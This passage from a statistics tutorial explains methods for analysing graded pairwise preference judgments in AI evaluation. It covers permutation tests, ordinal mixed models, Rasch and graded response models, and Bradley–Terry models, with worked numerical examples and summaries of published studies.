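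Flipping signs assumes symmetry. If three-quarters of raters lean towards B by one grade and a quarter lean towards A by three, the population average is zero, but with enough raters the signed-rank test will still give a significant result in favour of B. A sign-flip test of the average is more reliable here, because the distribution of the mean over many raters is close to symmetric even when the distribution of individual ratings is not. *Randomization Inference* (2024) gives general conditions under which approximate symmetry is enough in large samples.

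This defence is weaker with few raters. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that researchers often justify symmetry on the grounds that each unit's value is itself an average of many observations. In a preference study, averaging over more prompts reduces the noise in each rater's grades, but it doesn't correct a skewed distribution of opinion across raters. According to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), a test with a small, fixed number of clusters (here, raters) requires errors that are symmetric around zero, so the p-value of 6/64 is exact only if that condition holds.

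Simulations give these tests modest support. Arawjo generated paired scores on a five-grade scale for samples of 20 to 100:

| Test | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Signed-rank | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Permutation | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Sign test | 2.5% | 40.8% |

Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test, partly because it is slightly more conservative in small samples. The same figures could justify the t-test, which also kept false positives below 5% on average and detected slightly more real effects. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison by Nanna and Sawilowsky, in which a rank test did better than the t-test both at limiting false positives and at detecting real effects. That study compared separate groups of people, so it is weaker evidence about repeated judgments.

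A permutation test can also provide a confidence interval. The analyst subtracts a candidate value from every rater's mean and repeats the test. The interval consists of the values that the test does not reject. In the example, the 96.9% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 1.50, the range of the six means. The t-test's interval was narrower, from 0.02 to 1.40.

The interval and the p-value don't separate the sources of variation. Separating and estimating them requires a model of the individual judgments. The Friedman test gives strong evidence that the prompts differ, but its p-value doesn't measure how much of the variance they account for. A sign-flip test on six means can't distinguish a real difference in raters' leanings from noise in their grades.

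## Ordinal mixed models

An ordinal mixed model describes each judgment individually, so with enough data it can separate real differences between raters from noise. It also estimates the spacing between grades, which a t-test takes from the numbers −3 to +3. But the analyst has to make assumptions about an unobserved preference.

### From latent preference to grade

The usual choice is the *cumulative model*, in which six thresholds divide the latent preference into the seven grades. Latent preferences vary from judgment to judgment around a central value, the *location*, and the analyst assumes a shape for that variation. Then

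P(grade k or lower) = F(threshold k − location)

where k counts grades from the bottom of the scale and F(z) is the share of the assumed distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the location is 0.8 in favour of B and the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. With a logistic distribution, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

1. The rater prefers A if the latent preference is below −0.5. The probability is F(−0.5 − 0.8) = F(−1.3) = 0.214.
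2. The rater answers "about the same" or lower if it is below 0.5. The probability is F(−0.3) = 0.426, and subtracting 0.214 leaves 0.21 for a tie.
3. The remaining 0.57 is the probability that the rater prefers B.

The same subtraction gives every grade. These values for the location and thresholds come close to reproducing the six-by-four example:

| | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
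| Model | 4% | 6% | 12% | 21% | 24% | 18% | 15% |
| The 24 grades | 0% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 29% | 17% | 13% |

Statisticians call the inverse of F the *link function*. A logistic distribution gives the logit link and a normal distribution gives the probit link. The choice mostly changes the units. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation about 1.8 times that of the standard normal, so a location of 0.8 with a logit link corresponds to about 0.44 with a probit link. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted both to the same comparisons and got similar estimates after this conversion. Some software also offers skewed distributions, but these don't suit comparisons because swapping the names A and B should mirror the results, which requires a symmetric distribution.

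In Agresti's data, 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, using a seven-grade scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. With the logit link, the thresholds on each side of zero were 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40. A mild preference therefore covered 0.46 units of latent preference, and a moderate one covered 1.57, over three times as much.

### Coding a comparison

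Most tutorials explain the cumulative model with ratings of one thing at a time, and analysts who copy those models for comparisons can lose the estimate of overall preference. Adding 1 to the location and to every threshold changes none of the probabilities, so the software has to hold something constant. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, an online chapter of worked examples, explains that the R package *brms* fixes the latent mean at 0 and estimates all the thresholds. If the analyst has coded every grade as a preference for B, the overall preference for B shifts the thresholds and gets no coefficient of its own. In the example, *brms* would report thresholds of −3.3, −2.3, −1.3, −0.3, 0.7 and 1.7.

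*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) used an ordinal mixed model. Its outcome was the difference, from −4 to +4, between a participant's rating of a language model's answer and their rating of a human's answer. The system coefficients compare Gemini and Llama with GPT, so they don't measure whether participants preferred the language models' answers to the humans'. The thresholds capture that preference. Subtracting one rating from another also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, as the signed-rank test does.

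A different coding solves the first problem. The analyst records each grade as a preference for the response on the right, whichever system wrote it, and adds a variable x that is +1 when B is on the right and −1 when B is on the left:

P(grade k or lower) = F(threshold k − β × x)

The coefficient β now measures the preference for B. As long as B appears on each side in some comparisons, we can estimate β separately from the thresholds, because the thresholds stay the same when B changes sides.

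The thresholds now show side bias instead. If raters have no side bias, the thresholds are symmetric around zero. Suppose all six were 0.3 lower than in the example, so that raters chose the right-hand response more readily. With β still at 0.8, raters would prefer B in 65% of judgments when it was on the right and in 50% when it was on the left. In a study that always put B on the right, part of this side bias would look like a difference in quality.

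The R package *ordinal* can make thresholds symmetric around either an estimated centre or zero, as Christensen describes in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*. The two versions differ only in the position of the centre, so comparing their fit is a simple test for side bias. *Paired comparisons with ties* uses a similar term in its analysis of patients' preferences between creams, giving the cream applied first an advantage like that of a home team.

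### Random effects for raters and items

Raters differ both in how much they like B and in how much they favour one side. Items differ too, because B answers some prompts better than others. The mixed version of the model includes all three:

location = (β + rater's slope + item's slope) × x + rater's intercept

A rater's random slope is the difference between that rater's preference for B and the average preference, and the random intercept is the rater's own side bias. In the notation of both R packages, the model is `grade ~ x + (1 + x | rater) + (0 + x | item)`.

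The meaning of a random intercept therefore depends on the coding. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), people rated captioned videos one at a time, and the models include an intercept for each participant and each video. A participant's intercept captures generosity, as in PRISM-X. In a comparison coded by side, a rater's intercept captures only a habit of choosing left or right. An analyst who copies the intercept from a ratings study but omits the slope does not account for differences in how much raters like B.

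*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) applies the fuller structure to ungraded choices. Listeners heard two voices speak the same reply. Half picked the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half picked the agent they would rather talk to. The model includes an overall tendency to pick the first or second voice, each listener's own tendency, and each listener's view of each speech system.

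Agresti shows that allowing for dependence between a rater's judgments can substantially change a test's result. In a second experiment, 53 students each compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs on a five-grade scale. When the analysis treated all the comparisons as independent, the test for any difference between the drinks gave a statistic of 7.79 (p ≈ 0.02). When it allowed for dependence within each student, the statistic fell to 3.41 (p ≈ 0.18). Most of the change came from smaller estimated differences between the drinks, as the standard errors barely changed. Agresti did not use random effects for this analysis and warns against generalising from one small dataset.

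### The average rater and the population

Suppose raters' slopes have a standard deviation of 1.0. A rater one standard deviation below average then has a location of −0.2 and leans slightly towards A. Averaging over the whole population of raters gives different probabilities from those of the average rater:

| | Prefers B | Tie | Prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater one standard deviation below average | 33% | 24% | 43% |
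| Average rater | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| Rater one standard deviation above average | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| All raters together | 56% | 19% | 25% |

The last row differs from the second because probabilities don't change evenly as the location moves. Moving one standard deviation down from the average adds 21 points to A's share, while moving one up removes only 12. The two rows differ more when raters disagree more. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the average rater's probabilities stay the same, but A's share in the population rises to 31% and ties fall to 14%.

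Both sets of probabilities are correct, but they measure different things. A developer who wants to know how often users will prefer B needs the population figure. The average rater's figure describes someone in the middle of the range of opinion. A third quantity, the share of raters who lean towards B at all, is 79% when the standard deviation is 1.0.

Girard and colleagues report both kinds of probability. Their first study compared six commercial speech systems, and its figures are for a typical listener. For that listener, one system, Rime, had a 68% chance of being judged more human-sounding than an average system, but only a 49% chance of being the one the listener would rather talk to. Their second study compared the systems with recordings of human actors and averaged over listeners, who preferred to talk to the system in 36% of trials. Figures from the two studies are not directly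 comparable because they are different kinds of probability.

*PLURAL* (2026) tested a model trained to reflect the values of different countries and reported that evaluators preferred it to an untuned model with a probability of 0.66. The estimate was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where it was not significantly different from chance. The analysis used a mixed logistic model with an intercept for each participant and each question. Estimates from such models usually describe a typical participant and question, so the proportion across all judgments is probably a little closer to one half. The outcome was whether the evaluator chose the tuned model, so a participant's intercept represents a leaning towards that model rather than towards one side.

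The model also estimates how each rater and item differs from the average. Through *shrinkage*, it pulls extreme estimates towards the average, especially when they rest on few judgments. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) recommends such estimates over raw averages for researchers who publish ratings of words or pictures. In a preference study, if R4 had stopped after P1, shrinkage would keep R4's slope near the average until there was more evidence.

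### Fitting the model

Cumulative mixed models are still uncommon. Syiem and Velloso counted eight uses in their sample of 94 papers. The *ordinal* package fits these models by searching for the parameter values that make the data most probable. The *brms* package is Bayesian, so the analyst also has to state prior assumptions, or *priors*.

*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) is a typical Bayesian example. Participants rated the acceptability of sentences from 1 to 7. The priors for the thresholds and coefficients were normal distributions centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The prior for the spread between participants was a half-Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10, which puts half its probability on values above 10. That prior would be too loose for a preference study with few raters. On the logit scale, a spread of only 5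 would mean that half the raters each favoured one system more than nine times in ten. Data from hundreds of raters outweigh such a prior, but data from six may not. With so few raters, the analyst should check whether a tighter prior changes the conclusion.

*Ordinal Predicted Variable* gives each threshold a wide normal prior. Syiem and Velloso mention an alternative that gives every grade equal prior probability. With seven grades and a probit link, this centres the thresholds at about ±0.18, ±0.57 and ±1.07.

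A cumulative model without random effects is easy to fit. According to Christensen, its basic form has a single best solution, which the software finds almost instantly. Random effects make fitting harder because the software must average over all the values the unseen deviations might take. It may then fail to converge, stopping before it finds a stable answer, or it may produce a singular fit. Bayesian software runs several searches from different starting points and compares them with the R-hat statistic, which should be very close to 1. The study of comparative illusions ran four searches of 2,000 steps, discarded the first half of each, and reported an R-hat of 1 for every coefficient.

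Rare grades also make thresholds hard to estimate. Nobody in the six-by-four example answered "A much better", so the data contain no information about the lowest threshold. When Syiem and Velloso fitted the model to an 11-grade workload rating from the home exercise study, the software returned only seven of the ten thresholds. In *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a model of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.12 for the lowest threshold and 0.40 for the highest, because few of the ratings were high. Merging a rare grade with its neighbour can help. In a comparison, the analyst should merge the matching grades on both sides to keep the scale symmetric. Syiem and Velloso suggest considering other methods for sliders with around 100 positions, like the one in PRISM-X.

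### How many random effects to include

Analysts disagree about how many random effects to include. Some use the *maximal* structure, which includes every random effect that the design allows. Their main worry is that leaving out rater slopes can produce many false positives. Suppose 30 raters each judge 20 items, and their preferences between two systems average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across raters. By a rough calculation, a model with rater intercepts but no rater slopes would produce a significant preference in about 40% of such studies, rather than the intended 5%.

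Others reply that small studies have too little data to support so many terms. Either the fit fails, or estimating variances near zero reduces statistical power. They prefer to start with a simple model and add only the terms that improve the fit, or to start with the maximal structure and simplify it.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) shows how much the data can limit a model's random effects. It models votes between pairs of answers. For one automated judge, the model has 11 sets of random slopes, which vary by question type, subject and the pair of language models that wrote the answers. For human votes in a dataset with only 169 observations, the data could support at most a random intercept for each of eight research fields.

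*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of how language models judge moral dilemmas, chose among three structures for its cumulative mixed model by comparing how well they fitted the data. Letting the effect of repeating a dilemma (the slope) vary between dilemmas fitted significantly better than giving each dilemma only its own intercept (p < 0.001). Such a test works well with plenty of data. In a small study, a non-significant result may mean only that there were too few raters to detect the variation, and leaving out the varying slope can then still produce false positives.

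A third approach fixes the order of simplification in advance. *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (2025), a study of robots that style hair, used linear mixed models with random effects for participants, tasks and demonstrations. If a model was singular, a simpler one replaced it, but every model kept the participant intercept.

A fixed order for dropping terms is a good idea because it stops analysts from choosing whichever structure gives the result they want. For comparisons coded by side, however, the rater's slope is the term to keep. Analysts can drop the correlation between slopes and intercepts first, then the intercepts, since side bias largely cancels when B appears equally often on each side. Whether to keep the item's slope depends on whether the study is meant to apply to other prompts. If the software cannot estimate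 even the rater's slope, averaging each rater's grades is safer than fitting an ordinal model without that slope.

### Checking the assumptions

The cumulative model uses one coefficient for the whole scale. In Agresti's interpretation, with a logit link and no side bias, the odds that B wins by at least a given margin are e^(2β) times the odds that A wins by at least that margin. In the worked example, this ratio is e^1.6, or about 5, whether the margin is "slightly better" or "much better". Statisticians call this use of a single coefficient the *proportional odds* assumption.

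Anyone can check it roughly by counting. In the six-by-four example, B wins 14 of the 24 judgments, so its odds of winning are 14/10, or 1.4. A wins five, so its odds are 5/19, or 0.26. The ratio of these odds is 5.3, and half its logarithm gives β = 0.84. If only "better" and "much better" count as wins, B wins seven and A wins two, and the ratio is 4.5. The two ratios are close, although 24 judgments from six people are too few to reveal much of a difference.

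The proportional odds assumption fails when B often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. Suppose that out of 100 judgments, 55 find B slightly better, five find B much better, 20 are ties and 20 find A much better. The odds that B is preferred are 6 times the odds that A is preferred, but the odds that B is much better are only about 0.2 times the odds that A is much better. A single coefficient would blend the two ratios and hide B's occasional large losses. Syiem and Velloso recommend testing the assumption and, where necessary, letting some effects differ between thresholds. The estimated thresholds can then end up in the wrong order, and Christensen notes that the *ordinal* package flags such a fit as invalid.

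The basic model also assumes that latent preferences have the same spread in every condition, but raters might agree less about poems than about arithmetic. If the spread doubled while the location stayed at 0.8, raters would prefer B in 54% of judgments and A in 34%, and a model with equal variances would estimate a preference about half as strong. An extended model divides the difference between threshold and location by a spread that can vary with the type of prompt. According to Taylor and colleagues, mixed models in the *ordinal* package assume equal variances, whereas *brms* can estimate different ones.

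A third assumption is that all raters share the same thresholds. Taylor and colleagues simulated five patterns of scale use on a five-grade scale. The same latent value of 2.5 became a 3 under one pattern, a 4 under two and a 5 under the other two. A random intercept doesn't correct for this, because it moves all of a rater's thresholds together without changing the distances between them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor gave stronger grades than those from another, so separate thresholds for each vendor would be a sensible start. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes models in which thresholds depend on characteristics of the rater and also vary at random. Item response models can also estimate how sharply each rater distinguishes between responses.

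It also helps to compare the model's predictions with raters' answers. Cattelan uses data from 303 students in Vienna who chose between universities for a semester abroad and could answer "no preference". For the comparison of London and Paris, the model predicts that 61% prefer London, 11% have no preference and 28% prefer Paris. The actual figures were 61%, 9% and 30%. When predictions are further off, the pattern of errors often shows which assumption has failed. For instance, if the model predicts too few answers at both ends of the scale, this suggests that raters differ more than the model allows.

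### Adjacent-category and sequential models

An *adjacent-category* model compares each grade only with the next one up, which makes single grades easier to interpret. For two of the ribbons in Agresti's data, the odds that a mild preference favoured the better one were 3.4. The model squares this for a moderate preference, giving 11.5, and cubes it for a strong one, giving 38.9. Estimating the spacing from the data changed these odds to 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9 but did not significantly improve the fit. Adjacent-category models can also let an effect differ between grades without putting thresholds in the wrong order. But they lack the cumulative model's simple account of a single feeling that crosses one threshold after another. The two models fitted the ribbon data about equally well, so ease of interpretation is a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

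A *sequential* model assumes that people reach each grade only by passing through the ones below. This assumption suits outcomes such as how many replies a user reads before giving up, but it makes little sense for graded preferences, because a rater doesn't consider "A much better" first and work upwards.

### Reporting the results

The most common complaint about ordinal mixed models is that they are hard to interpret. A coefficient of 0.8 on a logit scale means little to most readers, and converting it to an odds ratio can mislead them. Syiem and Velloso reanalyzed the virtual reality study, found an odds ratio of 0.303 for physical demand, and described one group as about 3.3 times less likely to report higher demand. This description treats odds as probabilities. In the worked example, the odds ratio is about 5, but B's probability of 57% is only 2.7 times A's 21%.

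Probabilities avoid this problem. For the worked example, researchers could report that a typical rater prefers B in 57% of judgments and A in 21%, and that across all raters the figures are 56% and 25%. Each percentage needs a confidence interval. Girard and colleagues obtained theirs by drawing 4,000 plausible sets of coefficients from the fitted model and converting each set into probabilities. The model can also produce an average grade for readers who are used to one. In the example, this is 0.72, almost the same as the 0.71 in the six-by-four table.

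Syiem and Velloso also recommend reporting the coefficients and thresholds with their standard errors, any checks of the assumptions, and a plot of the raw grades. A preference study should add the standard deviation of the raters' slopes, because an average slope of 0.8 can occur both when nearly all raters lean towards B and when a third of them prefer A.

This answers the complaint about interpretation, but a reader still cannot check the whole analysis by hand. Counting wins and losses gives a good approximation to β, but the raters' variance has to be estimated with software, and the estimate can depend on the prior and on which random effects the analyst kept. Publishing the individual grades and the code lets others test those choices. Reporting a t-test on the rater means alongside the model also helps, because a large disagreement between the two would show that the conclusion depends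 on the model's assumptions.

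## Item response and paired-comparison models

An ordinal mixed model accounts for differences between raters mainly to estimate the preference for B. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, treat those differences as results in their own right. Their main tool is *item response theory*, a family of models developed for exams. A student's answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, so the models estimate both on one scale. In a study of AI systems, the responses take the place of the students, and the difficulty of earning a high grade depends on the survey questions and the raters.

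Supporters of this approach also want researchers to check that the scale works before relying on its results. Raters may never use some of the grades, or one survey question may measure something different from the others, and an average would hide both problems. Most of these models began with ratings of single responses, which are also the simplest place to start.

### The graded response model

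Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the *graded response model* from the idea behind the cumulative model. The unobserved quantity is now the quality of one response, and a survey question adds random noise to it before thresholds turn the result into a grade. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold k)))

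Each response has a quality, and each survey question has a set of thresholds and a *discrimination*. Threshold k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of receiving grade k or higher. Discrimination describes how closely the grades given on that question follow quality.

If the threshold for a grade of 4 is 0.5 and the discrimination is 1, a response of quality 1 gets at least a 4 in 62% of ratings, and a response of quality 0 does so in 38%. If the discrimination is 3 instead, the figures are 82% and 18%, so the question separates the two responses much better.

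The model adds a discrimination for each survey question, which multiplies the response's quality. If every question has the same discrimination, that shared value only sets the units, and the model becomes an ordinal mixed model with a random intercept for each response and separate thresholds for each question. Stretching or shifting the whole scale changes none of the probabilities, so analysts usually fix the standard deviation of quality at 1. The shared discrimination is then the standard deviation of the random intercepts.

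Estimating a separate discrimination for each question lets some questions count more than others. If answers about "overall impression" are only weakly related to what the other questions jointly measure, the model gives that question a low discrimination. But a high discrimination only shows that a question agrees with the rest. If most of the questions reward long answers, the model will give a low discrimination to a question that ignores length.

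Choi and colleagues used the model to test seven AI judges, which are language models that grade other systems' output. Instead of different survey questions, they gave each judge four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They checked whether the judge's grades were about equally precise under all four versions, and whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality was real rather than estimation error. No judge met both standards on every criterion. When the judges assessed whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, only 34% to 53% of the variation was real.

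The same study shows that judges can do well on such a check by being consistent, without measuring what people measure. On generated images, the share of real variation was 80% to 96%, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's. The method also covers only ratings of single outputs, and Choi and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The graded response model above has no term for the rater. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends the work of the statistician Georg Rasch, adds one. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

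log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

- **Quality** is the property of the response that the study measures.
- **Difficulty** belongs to the survey question. High grades are rarer on difficult questions.
- **Severity** belongs to the rater. Severe raters give lower grades to everything.
- **Threshold k** describes how hard it is to move from grade k − 1 to grade k, whoever is rating.

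Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold between the two grades is 0.2. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds are 0.8, so the higher grade is 2.2 times as likely as the lower one. For a rater of severity 1, the log-odds are −0.2, so the higher grade is 0.8 times as likely as the lower one.

This formula has no discrimination term because the model deliberately gives every question and every rater the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains why for questions with two possible answers. If one response is one unit better than another, its odds of getting the higher answer are e^1, or about 2.7, times as great on every question, because the question's difficulty cancels. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which questions the researchers asked. If raters answer the same questions about every response,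 a response's total score also contains all the information the answers give about its quality.

Neither property holds when discriminations can differ between questions. Which question is harder can then depend on the quality of the response. For example, one question might have a threshold of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and another a threshold of 0.5 and a discrimination of 3. A response of quality 0 gets the higher answer 50% of the time on the first question and 18% on the second, so the second is harder. For a response of quality 1.5, the rates are 82% and 95%, so the first is harder.

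Rasch's followers therefore require the data to fit the model. When the fit is poor, they rewrite the survey question, retrain the rater or reconsider what they are measuring, rather than add parameters. Most other statisticians would change the model. Choi and colleagues, for instance, rejected equal discriminations as too restrictive for judges whose sensitivity varies with the wording of their instructions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a compromise in which raters may differ in consistency as well as severity. It criticizes the usual versions for assuming that quality is normally distributed and that a rater's severity never changes during the work.

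The Rasch requirement that data fit the model suits a team that can pilot its rating form, revise it and use it for years. It suits a finished dataset of preferences less well, because a rater who fits badly may be careless or may want something different from an AI system, and dropping that rater changes the population the result describes. An analyst with a finished dataset can fit the model with equal and with free discriminations and check whether the conclusions change.

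### Testing a scale for hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the Rasch checks to language models' ratings of hate speech. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people annotated 50,070 social media comments. The annotation form has ten questions, which range from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same form to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for 5,990 of the comments. They then fitted the Rasch model to the language models' answers alone. The resulting order of comments, from least to most hateful, had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the order on the human scale.

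The thresholds looked worse, because on a working scale they should rise from grade to grade, but for the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide they were in no consistent order. Yet the language models agreed closely with one another about violence. Their Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.758 for violence, 0.723 for dehumanising language and 0.547 for genocide.

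Raters who use only the two ends of a scale can agree perfectly and still produce disordered thresholds. A Rasch threshold is the point at which two neighbouring grades are equally likely. With three grades and thresholds of −1 and 1, a response in the middle of the scale gets the middle grade 58% of the time. If the thresholds are reversed, it gets the middle grade 16% of the time, and that grade is not the most likely one at any level of quality.

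This also makes the finding less alarming. Few comments partly call for violence, so the disordered thresholds may only mean that the question needs fewer grades. The human answers had also needed fewer grades, and the creators of the corpus had merged the genocide question's five answers into two. The comparison with agreement is also slightly inexact, because the alphas come from 70 reference comments and the thresholds from all 5,990. A seven-grade preference scale could show the same pattern if raters seldom chose "slightly better". The first check would be to count how often they used each grade.

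The severity estimates are more informative. Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the human scale and found that all of them flagged hateful features more readily than the median human annotator. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less likely to flag these features. For GPT-OSS 120B, it nearly halved the odds of moving up to the next, more hateful answer. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, so a single severity estimate per rater was not enough.

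### Checking and correcting raters

Another check compares each grade with the one the fitted model predicts. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the grades from eight human raters and from 17 AI judges, who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. They then measured the typical gap between the grades and the model's predictions for each summary and survey question. These gaps had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and AI judges. When they kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for the gaps stayed at 0.09.

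They conclude that people and AI judges find different cases hard to judge. This is probably true to some degree, since the AI judges' gaps were unusually large on one question, whether a summary was consistent with the article. But each human figure averages the gaps of eight raters, or three in the expert version, and the noise from so few raters would pull any correlation towards zero.

Researchers can also use the estimates to correct the grades. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed seven-grade ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 raters. They estimated a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater. A rater whose thresholds lie far apart rarely uses the outer grades, so the thresholds capture *centrality*, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Three raters were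 mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters also kept strongly to the middle.

The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI models. Adjusting for rater effects changed the ranking of these sources, and some AI models trained on human feedback moved up. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model to each source because the data could not support one model of all 19. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero. Unless something puts the fits on a common scale, part of the difference between two sources' estimates may come from their different zeros, so the new ranking is weak evidence about which source was better.

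### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

Models for comparisons are older than item response theory. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces a feeling of varying strength, and that people choose whichever object produces the stronger feeling at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Both have the form

P(B beats A) = F(strength of B − strength of A)

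F is the normal cumulative distribution function in Thurstone's model and the logistic one in Bradley and Terry's, so choosing between the models means choosing between a probit and a logit link. In the Viennese students' choices between universities, Cattelan estimates London's strength at 0.98 and Milan's at 0.24. With these estimates, Thurstone's model predicts that London wins 77% of the time, which matches the observed rate when each tie counts as half a win.

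Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, for example by giving one system a strength of 0. For the same reason, the strengths, like the grades themselves, do not show whether any system is good.

These models are most useful with three or more systems. Five systems form ten pairs, but the model describes all ten with four free strengths, and it can predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. However, it cannot represent circular results like those of Efron's dice. If a system wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is also infinite. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) avoids this by using priors that make very large differences unlikely.

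Paired-comparison models need an extra parameter to allow for ties. In Roger Davidson's 1970 version, when this parameter is zero, two equally strong systems each win a third of comparisons and tie the remaining third. With the same setting, if B is two units stronger than A, B wins 67% of comparisons, A wins 9% and 24% are ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, a comparison is a tie when the perceived difference lies between two thresholds. Using six thresholds instead of two extends their model to the seven-grade scale. The seven-grade model is the same as the ordinal model coded by side, with β equal to the difference in strength, so a study of only two systems gains nothing by switching to it.

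The basic models treat all judgments as independent. The psychometrician Ulf Böckenholt added random effects for raters:

strength of a system for one rater = its average strength + the rater's deviation for that system

The difference between a rater's deviations for two systems is the random slope of an ordinal mixed model. With more than two systems, the deviations can be correlated, since raters who like one long-winded system may well like another.

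Comparisons cannot fully reveal these correlations. Cattelan gives an example with three objects. In one version, raters' deviations are independent and each has variance 1. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the deviations are correlated. The difference between any two objects has variance 2 in both versions, so no set of comparisons could distinguish them. A study can therefore estimate how much raters disagree about the difference between A and B, but not which of the two they disagree about more.

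*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites the more general result that, when raters have different preferences, choices between two responses are not enough to identify how those preferences are distributed, and researchers need rankings of at least three. Böckenholt's approach assumes that the deviations are normally distributed and relies on several judgments from each rater.

### What cancels in a comparison

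Severity is the Rasch model's name for the strictness that comparing two responses removes. Suppose a rater's impression of a response is discrimination × (quality − severity). The difference between the impressions of B and A is

discrimination × (quality of B − quality of A)

A rater's severity cancels out of a paired comparison, and so would the difficulty of the survey question. Cattelan makes a similar point about raters' characteristics. A student's age applies equally to both objects in every comparison, so the model cannot include it by itself. It can include knowledge of French, because that raises the strength of one object, Paris, by 0.65.

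Discrimination does not cancel. Neither do the thresholds that a rater applies to the felt difference. The table starts from the earlier worked example, in which the latent preference for B is 0.8 and the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and changes one thing at a time:

| Rater | Prefers A | Tie | Prefers B | "B much better" (included in previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 21% | 21% | 57% | 15% |
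| More severe | 21% | 21% | 57% | 15% |
| A quarter of the discrimination | 33% | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Twice the discrimination | 11% | 14% | 75% | 29% |
| Thresholds half as far from zero | 26% | 11% | 63% | 39% |

Low discrimination moves the result closer to a draw. Narrow thresholds have little effect on which option wins, but they more than double the share of "much better" grades, which would noticeably raise this rater's average grade.

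*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares single-work ratings with paired comparisons from annotators who judged aesthetic quality. When they rated one work at a time on a five-grade scale, their average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their grades at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared works in pairs, as one would expect if differences in severity had cancelled. They still used the comparison scale differently, declaring ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons.

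Several recent models put rater differences back into the Bradley–Terry model or into the processing of scores:

- *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the difference in strength by a number for each annotator. At 0 the annotator answers at random, and at 1 the standard model applies.
- *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' preferences between answers to questions about mental healthcare, estimates an offset and a slope for each annotator. It leaves both out when calculating the final preferences.
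- *PEBS* (2026) deals with scores from 0 to 100 that developers use to train reward models. It estimates how each rater shifts and stretches the scale, then applies shrinkage to those estimates.

Items must differ for an analysis to separate a rater's discrimination from the rater's taste. If B were equally far ahead on every prompt, a rater who often chose A could be careless or could prefer A. The prompts in the six-by-four example differ, and R4's grades rise by about 1.16 for each one-grade rise in the item's mean, while R5's rise by 0.83. By this crude measure, R4 is more discriminating than R5, even though R4 likes B least. Four grades per rater are far too few to establish this, and R5's grade on P1 could not go higher because it was already at the top of the scale.

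### Measuring the raters' tastes

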